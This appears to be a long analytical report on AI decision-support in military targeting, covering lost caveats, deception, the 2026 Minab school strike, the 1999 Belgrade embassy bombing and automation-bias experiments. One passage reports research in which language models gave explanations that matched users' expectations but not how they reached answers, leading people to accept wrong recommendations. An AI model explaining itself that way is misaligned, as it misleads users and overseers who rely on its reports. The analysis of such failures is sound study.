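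Even a well-calibrated score can be lost at the next step, because software usually applies a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.6, detections with scores of 0.61 and 0.98 get the same yellow box. A planning program that then treats every box as a fact compounds the error, because a plan that needs ten boxes to be right is much less certain than any one of them.

The wording of a score matters too. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare a message that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one that gives the past record: in 90 per cent of cases with the same indicators, unrest followed within a certain number of weeks. They prefer the second because it leaves the prediction to the reader. Adding the number of cases would improve it further, since nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

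### Deception

An enemy can cause most of these faults on purpose, for example by hiding a unit so that it goes unrecorded or by placing a decoy that is recorded as real. A decoy that looks real on one camera will probably look real on a second, so two matching detections are only slightly better evidence than one. Evidence from a different kind of sensor, such as a radio receiver, is more useful because the enemy has to fake it in a different way.

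Skilled opponents also distort what a model learns. Probasco and colleagues observe that some adversaries are better than others at avoiding collection, and that armed forces conceal their rarest and most valuable equipment. The available data therefore cover careless units best. A model trained on these data may perform well against a careless opponent but badly against a skilled one, and tests on the same data would not reveal the difference.

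A human analyst may suspect a trick because a site is too easy to find. If the record has fields only for the type of object and the score, the analyst has nowhere to note that suspicion, and it will not reach the commander.

Deception can also make a force distrust good information. Another study from CSET describes how decision makers who discover that an enemy has compromised an AI system could become unsure whether critical capabilities still work, and might even escalate deliberately if war seemed close. The study calls this a core dilemma, since leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty but the technology also creates new uncertainty.

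### Summaries that drop the caveats

A summary has to leave things out, and a caveat is often the easiest thing to cut. For example, an intelligence officer might write this about the building at the bend: "One source reported an ammunition depot here in 2016. A drone saw two lorries last week. Present use unknown." A summary for brigade headquarters might then read "Reported ammunition depot with recent vehicle activity", and a second, for the commander's morning briefing, might read "Active ammunition depot". Each version is a plausible shortening of the one before, but neither the officer nor the source claimed that the building is an active depot now.

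Human staffs have always dropped caveats from reports, but a language model can do it to every report in the building within a minute. The models in the mission-analysis tests omitted far more than they invented, so a commander should probably worry more about a missing caveat, such as "present use unknown", than about an invented depot.

Probasco and colleagues argue that whether a summary is safe depends on the reader's knowledge. A tool that summarises reports may be reasonable for a trained intelligence officer, but they would not give it to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot missed indicators and errors. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help. They cite research in which language models gave reasons that matched the user's expectations but not how the model had reached its answer, and these explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.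 People in the field told Manson that the capacity for error can be controlled rather well, and Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) that this needs continual testing.

The loss of caveats is more serious because of the commander's position in the chain. In *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) coded the themes of 388 academic, military and institutional sources and concluded that decision-support systems move people from deliberating to validating machine-generated options. Someone who validates an option sees mainly the end product and cannot weigh a caveat that never reached them. Whether people in that position notice errors is a question for experiments.

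### Questions that more data cannot settle

Better records would fix many of these faults, but CSET's 2025 account also covers questions that good records alone would not answer. Probasco and colleagues ask of any decision-support system whether its purpose is clear, whether its data support its conclusions, and how people will use it.

Human decisions are harder to predict than physical events. A program can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is well understood and the measurements are direct. Weather is harder to predict, although forecasters have good instruments and long records of observations. Others can observe a person's opinions and intentions only through what that person says or does. There may also be very few past cases. A program can collect millions of social media posts, but there have been at most a few hundred uprisings to compare them with.

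Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data. This works for missiles, tanks and ships, whose behaviour engineers can test, but much less well for social or political decisions that nobody knows how to simulate. Probasco and colleagues add that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. They still consider such models useful for organising a decision and challenging assumptions, provided nobody treats the output as a forecast.

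Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, as it did when the enemy reserve could reach either crossing before dawn. Probasco and colleagues compare answering the question "What will my enemy do next?" to guessing an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. The comparison slightly overstates the uncertainty, because real enemies have habits, supply problems and roads they must use, which narrow their choices.

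Probasco and colleagues therefore advise commanders to decide in advance when and where a system may be used, to be ready to withdraw it when conditions change, and to have operators and units qualify on it regularly. Under this advice, a change in the weather or the enemy is a reason to test the software again. That is sensible, but a unit in the middle of a campaign may not have time.

### What the same tools can catch

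Software that passes on errors can also find them, often faster than a human staff can. Probasco describes manual targeting, the process without such software, as inefficient and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to granting permission to fire.

Comparing images is the clearest case. NGA's models examine pictures of a place over time and help analysts track changes there, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). The ten-year-old depot record described earlier had an 18 per cent chance of being out of date. If a program compares old and new pictures, detects nine in ten changes of use and raises no false alarms, that chance falls to about 2 per cent for a site that passes the check. No staff could make these comparisons by hand for thousands of sites. The program would still miss a depot that had become a clinic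 if the building looked the same from above.

The tools can also search more material. NGA analysts went through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how Delta lets commanders in Ukraine combine drone, satellite and other sensor data. False information from one source is then more likely to be compared with accurate information from another. Kraus recounts that during a live raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In Afghanistan, Palantir's earlier data platform revealed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times, a pattern that was hard to see while the reports were in separate files.

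Other programs look for weak reasoning. REASON, an American intelligence research project that Probasco and colleagues mention, aims to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. A similar tool could flag that the brigade's three reports have the same origin, or that the depot record conflicts with last week's drone footage.

A member of the Maven team went further and argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone feeds sooner. Kraus reports the claim and notes that Maven played no part in that strike. Nobody can test the claim, but it is reasonable to think that an additional check by AI would sometimes prevent a mistake, although the Barisha case shows that AI can also cause them.

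When a system produces more targets, all these checks must achieve a lower error rate to keep the number of bad targets from rising. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models to 5,000 afterwards. If 2 per cent of the targets rested on a bad record in both periods, the number of bad targets would rise from 20 to 100 a day. To keep it at 20, the checks would have to cut the share to 0.4 per cent. The checks also depend on somebody passing the correction to the database that planners use. The Decoder reports that this did not happen before an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran.

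## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The missiles hit their intended target. American planners had the right coordinates for the building, but their records still listed it as part of a naval base, which it had not been for about ten years.

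The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Almost everything known about the causes comes from journalists whose sources are mostly unnamed officials, some of whom may want another office to be blamed. The order of events is still fairly clear.

### From naval base to school

The school was called Shajareh Tayyebeh, or "Good Tree". Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name for children whose families have close ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers on the Guard base next door, and others came from the town. Girls and boys studied there in separate rooms, though many reports call it a girls' school.

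The building had once belonged to the base. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the fence between them was built some time between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, gives a later date. It reports that Bloomberg used commercial satellite images and found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. By either account, the Americans had at least eight years to notice the change.

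The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the American military's target data, kept the old entry. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives one likely reason. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and paid less attention to Iran's navy. In 2026 President Trump made that navy a leading target, so commanders suddenly needed records that few people had much reason to maintain before.

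An analyst noticed the school in 2019, according to Erfan's summary, but logged the finding in a system that was not linked to the main military intelligence database. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago but that word had not spread far enough among staffs and agencies. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, lists the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. All three accounts may come from the same few investigators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

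The analyst's note resembles the broken lorries in the river example, which the mechanics knew about but the planners did not. But the lorries had broken down only that day, whereas there were about seven years to get the note to the people who choose targets.

### The warnings and the last checks

Old target data are normal. According to the Oman Observer reprint, when the DIA's information on a site is old, American intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

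In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had gone ahead without this kind of check. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three CNN sources who described repeated warnings to verify the outdated intelligence again. According to Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the warnings were in the databases themselves. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. All of these sources are anonymous.

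The CNN account does not make clear whether the Minab record had its own warning or the warnings covered Iranian targets in general. A commander who overrides a warning on one record takes a specific risk with one building. A general warning is much easier to dismiss because it indicates only that an unknown number of targets are wrong, without identifying any of them.

It is also unclear how much time the commanders saved. In a hypothetical case where 500 of 1,000 records needed another look and each took an analyst an hour, fifty analysts would have finished in ten hours. A real check might take much longer if it needed new imagery, but the delay could still have been small compared with the years the records had gone unchecked.

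Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, used interviews with former military leaders to describe what should have happened next. The base would have been a deliberate target, chosen from a list that US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, has built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and the building would have come off it if anyone had identified it as a school. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail.

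Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. Reviewers request it after they notice an anomaly, but a reviewer who has only an old picture of a naval base sees nothing unusual. The software best suited to finding the change would therefore run only if somebody already suspected one. An ordinary internet search might have revealed the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

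### The morning of the strike

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At around 9:40 a.m., news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, and teachers in Minab began phoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. A father who lived nearby fetched his ten-year-old son. He offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. A Minab resident gave this account to the Associated Press, which checked its details against lists of the dead and rights groups' timelines.

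Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school at the time, according to the legal website Just Security, which counts three missiles across the whole compound. According to Erfan's summary, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings but could not verify how many weapons hit the school. These accounts are compatible because some missiles were aimed at the rest of the base.

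Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks it down as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The highest comes from Cohen, who cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Other reports say state media gave 168 as the total for everyone killed, so the higher figure may come from a misreading. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths, spent months matching names to victims and identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or under. It puts the total between 157 and 168. This is the best estimate available because it is based on named victims and does not depend on either government.

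### What the reviews have found

The American military assesses strike damage in stages. Cohen's sources say the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation had begun. President Trump had blamed Iran, although video showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

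In the third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. By early July, nobody had ordered this review. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance and suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA assessment of this kind had contradicted the president's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Another US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together, but one of the original sources said they could have run at the same time.

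Whichever is right, the sources say CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing the people involved. American forces were still bombing Iran, and commanders could have used that information to avoid another such mistake. The analyst's finding in 2019 had also failed to spread, in that case because two systems were not connected.

A general from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April. On 19 May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). An official told CNN that the findings were delayed because the failures went back years and involved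 several layers of possible mistakes.

In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to release the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for its release (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, 2026). No news of a release had appeared by early December. Within a month of the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and explained what happened.

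According to Crust News, an outlet hostile to the administration, Bloomberg said the closed report blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and called the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the UN report as not credible.

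### Four explanations

People who have examined the strike give four main explanations for it. They differ in how directly their sources could know.

| Explanation | Main account | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| People missed the school or failed to record it | Albergotti | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, nearly all unnamed |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence | Bloomberg, through Erfan | Unnamed officials involved in the internal review |
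| The Pentagon had cut the staff who protect civilians | Associated Press and Bloomberg | Wes Bryant, a former branch chief, by name; others unnamed |
| The opening schedule left too little time | Cohen and Bloomberg | Unnamed officials |

The evidence is strongest for human and database failure. The database entry was once correct, but nobody updated it, an error that can happen without AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since software can compare far more images and documents than people can.

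These accounts appeared within three weeks of the strike, before the investigators had reported. They explain why the record was wrong much better than they explain why nobody caught the error in the last days of February. Albergotti's headline blames humans rather than AI, but relying on software is also a human choice. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warns that people may come to depend on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

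According to Erfan's summary of what officials told Bloomberg, staff used Maven to build and vet the target lists, and some people at CENTCOM expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. If this is true, the staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, when the software may never have checked it.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first claim is reasonable, since the DIA maintains the records. But the officials' claim was about what Maven's users believed, and users can believe that a product does a job its maker never took on. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. The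 addition suggests that users in February had been counting on a check that Maven did not yet perform, or did not perform well, though companies often add safeguards after an accident without being at fault.

heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven took over the wrong classification from the database. Any system connected to that database would have done the same, including a spreadsheet. The difference is that people don't expect a spreadsheet to warn them about a school.

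The role of Anthropic's language model Claude is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. Finding a fixed site that had been on file for years did not require a language model. Claude might have summarised the file or helped to rank the target, but no public evidence shows that it did either.

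Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is probably irrelevant to the Minab strike, because the database already had a label for the school building and no model had to recognise it. Air Force Times does discuss the school alongside the old accuracy figure of about 60 per cent.

The third explanation is that the Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Congress had directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022. Hegseth cut it sharply, and according to Bryant, who worked there, this stopped it from updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and places of worship. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, civilian-harm staff across the department fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's own team fell from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

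That shows a check was missing, but not that it would have worked. Bryant says it was well known during his time at the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date, and the larger staff had not corrected the Minab entry either. More staff would still have helped in February. Ten people splitting the first day's 1,000 targets over 24 hours, without sleep, have about 14 minutes for each, while one person has less than a minute and a half. Fourteen minutes is enough to look at a recent satellite image and search for the name of the site. A team of ten could also have started checking the targets months before the war, if someone had shown them the list.

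The tight schedule is the simplest explanation for the bypassed warnings, but it explains only why staff missed the last chance to correct the base's record. The first day's strikes followed an order for an extensive assault in the final days of February, and officials told Bloomberg that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. The base was already on the list before that week, however, and someone could have corrected its record at any time since 2019.

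Time pressure is also hard to separate from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people who said that American and Israeli forces were using Maven in the campaign. If Maven accounts for the whole tenfold rise in daily strikes, a staff without it would have had to drop nine out of ten targets. The school would have had a 10 per cent chance of being hit that day if the staff had chosen targets at random. The actual chance could have been higher, because commanders set priorities and a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz may have been high on any list.

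A delay of even one day could have saved most of the children, because Iran had closed its schools by then. The missiles would probably still have destroyed the building, since the database would still have listed the school as a base. The pace of the first morning may therefore have greatly increased the number of deaths, even if it had nothing to do with the faulty record.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

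American forces had made a similar mistake long before Maven existed. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and wounding about twenty people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, about 300 metres away.

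George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target and had the target's correct street address, but no coordinates. An officer estimated the position from the pattern of house numbers on nearby streets and identified the wrong building. The method was suitable for navigating on foot, but not for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved to that site in 1996, but the officer's maps did not show it there.

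Other staffs then checked the target and should have caught the mistake. But several American databases, including those behind the no-strike lists, still had the embassy at its old address in another part of the city, so each check against them found no embassy at the proposed target. Reviewers also checked the coordinates against a file that already contained the officer's estimate, so the two were certain to match.

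One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but no one stopped the strike. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China's government rejected the American explanation as unconvincing, and some journalists have argued that the attack was deliberate.

On the American account, the buildings hit in Minab and Belgrade had both changed use or occupant years earlier, somebody inside the American system had relevant knowledge in each case, and the weapons hit the chosen coordinates precisely. But the Belgrade staff had the wrong location for a real target, while the Minab staff had the right location and an outdated description. Comparing old and new satellite images would have helped much more at Minab, where walls and a playground had appeared, than in Belgrade, where the embassy could have passed for an office building.

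Belgrade also suggests that more time might not have solved the problem at Minab. The target there was the only one that the CIA proposed in the whole campaign, and the staffs had weeks to examine it. Extra time helps only if people use it to consult a source that does not share the original mistake, such as a new photograph or a diplomat who has visited the embassy.

### How much of the blame belongs to AI?

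The DIA had too many sites to watch, it gave Iran's navy a low priority, and its analysts used systems that did not share their findings. These were the oldest frictions at Minab, and they had nothing to do with AI. Maven's main benefit is to bring scattered information together, but it did not remove any of these frictions in time. It could have if its sources had included the analyst's note, and this is one of the more serious criticisms of how the military used it.

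Commanders reportedly knew that much of the target data on Iran was old, and they chose to proceed. However, the people who developed the target did not know that this building was a school, because a gap between the databases had hidden that fact since 2019, before any recent software arrived.

Maven may also have hidden the fact that nobody had checked the record. An officer who builds a target list by hand knows which files were checked recently, but one who believes the software has checked them all has no reason to doubt any of them. This would be a clear case of software hiding friction, but it depends on unnamed officials whose account is public mainly through Bloomberg and those who repeat its reporting. The account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report. If the databases contained warnings, either Maven did not show them to the staff relying on it, or the staff saw them and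 senior commanders overruled them. Software would bear some of the blame in the first case and very little in the second.

Even with complete information, no one could calculate AI's share of the failure as a percentage. Suppose an outdated record has to pass three independent checks, and each catches half of the mistakes that reach it. One mistake in eight, or 12.5 per cent, gets through. If budget cuts remove one check, 25 per cent get through. If overreliance on software then makes another check useless, the figure rises to 50 per cent. In this order, the cuts add 12.5 percentage points and the overreliance adds 25. If the overreliance came first, those figures would be swapped. Each change doubles the proportion of mistakes that get through, so the number of points it adds depends on which change came first.

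It makes more sense to ask whether changing one thing would have prevented the strike. A correct entry in the DIA database almost certainly would have, since all accounts agree that a known school would have come off the target list. Comparing the entry with recent imagery would very probably have prevented it too. Whether the strike would have happened without Maven depends on what the staff would have done instead. They might have struck fewer targets and looked at each for longer, or they might have used the same outdated list and hit the school anyway, as their predecessors hit the embassy.

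The closed report could narrow this down if it shows whether Maven displayed the age of the Minab record, who saw the warnings, and how many minutes the last reviewer spent on the site. Investigators could also check the other thousand targets from that day for records of the same age. If many of those records were also wrong, the strike on the school was the worst result of a general failure to verify them. If only the Minab record was wrong, the analyst's missing note would explain much more of what happened.

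## Do commanders and staffs notice when the system is wrong?

Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and were reassured when it did not. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

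Anchoring is the pull of the first proposal on all later judgement. That proposal can come from a machine or from a person, such as a major guessing how long a bridge takes to build. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. A person rejects software's advice and trusts their own judgement, even when there is good reason to think the software is more reliable. An army that taught its officers only to distrust software would replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

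### Why both errors grow under time pressure

Suppose a program and an intelligence officer each judge which of 100 sites along a river the enemy holds. The program gets 90 sites right and the officer gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 72 | 18 |
| Program wrong | 8 | 2 |

The program and the officer disagree about 26 sites. If there is time to send a drone to those 26, and it settles each one correctly, the only mistakes left are the two sites where both were wrong. Without the drone, somebody has to choose whom to believe. Always siding with the program leaves 10 mistakes, and always siding with the officer leaves 20. Time pressure increases both kinds of error because it rules out the drone check that would have shown who was right.

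In this example, deferring to the program is the better of two bad habits only because the program is more accurate, and a staff in a war often cannot know whether its own program is.

Tired people also look for ways to save mental effort, such as accepting a ready-made answer. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, adds an emotional motive for following the machine, since an officer can then share the blame with it if people die. Anchoring grows under time pressure because dropping a first plan means building another, and a staff with an hour left will usually try to repair the one it has. Aversion to the system's advice can grow too, because reading the reasons behind the advice takes longer than falling back on a first impression.

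Better software can make its remaining errors harder to notice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes in 100 outputs and the staff catch six. An improved version makes only two, but the staff have stopped looking and catch neither. The upgrade is still worth having, because uncaught mistakes fall from four to two. Language models may encourage the same habit. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports a Wharton business school study in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results.

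### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, in which they could see only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer.

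After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers they were free to change. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overrate how well they understand AI. Confidence in one's own skill also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, while those who got none right switched after more than 25 per cent.

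Switching was about three percentage points more common in the harder rounds. These rounds gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Switching to correct advice is not a mistake, so these figures measure the advice's influence more than bias.

Kahn and colleagues separated the two by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 per cent for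 cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

This is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. They also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets got 77 per cent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. They think it may come from the cadets' training, but they did not test that.

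Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice, so that keeping a right answer counted as rejecting the advice. With five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

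Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of well-placed trust. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a description that had no connection with whether the advice was right. Such trust is sensible if an army's testing is good, though the same cadets would presumably trust a program that its developers had tested extensively in the wrong conditions.

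Participants in both experiments also had some protection against anchoring, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A staff that asks software for three courses of action lacks that protection, because it sees the software's answer first.

### Experiments with soldiers and officers

The largest recent military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite of automation bias. Shereshevsky published it in July with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence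 officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. His experiment is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines, though he stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

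An officer who approves fewer targets does not necessarily notice more errors. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. A trusting officer who cannot tell good targets from bad approves 90 of them, on average 81 good and nine bad. A sceptical officer with no better evidence approves 50, on average 45 good and five bad. The sceptic causes fewer wrongful strikes, but one approved target in ten is still wrong. To lower that proportion, the officer needs some way to tell which targets are bad.

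In 2024 Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees played a gunner deciding whether to shoot, and the researchers measured whether they decided correctly. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The object the stranger was holding mattered much more. In one series, trainees were considerably more likely to decide wrongly when it was a camera than when it was a rifle.

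The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The trainees could also watch the stranger directly, which a commander looking at a symbol on a map cannot do. The result suggests that people ignore a machine most easily when they have direct evidence.

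*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. The officers rated their trust in hypothetical military AI systems on a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the system and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was. These answers show that senior officers hold cautious opinions about AI, but the survey did not test what they do with a plausible plan under time pressure.

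### Two exercises at the Army War College

In July 2025, staff at the US Army War College watched officers work with such plans. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises that used Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

The exercise on 18 July was a Pacific wargame in a course for officers who serve on the staff of a theatre army, the army headquarters for a whole region. After problems in an earlier experiment, the organisers discouraged one team from using the software, Donovan, at first. As soon as the team had permission, it asked Donovan for solutions. The team built its thinking around the first recommendation, which looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources.

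About thirty minutes into play, the players realised that the plan needed resources they did not have. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

The half hour spent developing the first plan looks like anchoring. The remark looks like automation bias, because by then the player had evidence that the plan would fail. But the team did find the flaw, by playing the plan out until the shortage appeared. In a real operation, a staff might not discover such a flaw until a unit runs out of fuel.

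In the other exercise, on 1 July, army strategists on their basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply adopted it. But the proposal did not mention Taiwan or wider interests in the region. Taiwan was also missing from the scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's output. The lead facilitator revealed the omission by remarking that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

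Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason abductively, by which they mean inferring something useful about a situation without precedent. The exercise is poor evidence for so broad a claim. A war over Taiwan is one of the most discussed possibilities in modern strategy, and GPT-4o's training data certainly covered it. The model may have just answered the questions the students asked. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report anyone asking what the proposal had left out, and a newer model might have mentioned Taiwan unprompted. Their observation supports the narrower conclusion that software working from a staff's own papers can miss what the staff missed. In that case, its agreement with the staff gives a commander no extra reason for confidence.

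They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It comes from one team and one class, and they made no measured comparison with similar groups working without the software. The evidence shows that these failures can happen among trained officers, but not how often they do.

### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two older fatal cases show people making opposite mistakes with automated systems. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes. One crew member reported a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others reported that the aircraft was descending. US Navy investigators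 later found that recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed the aircraft sending a civilian code and climbing steadily.

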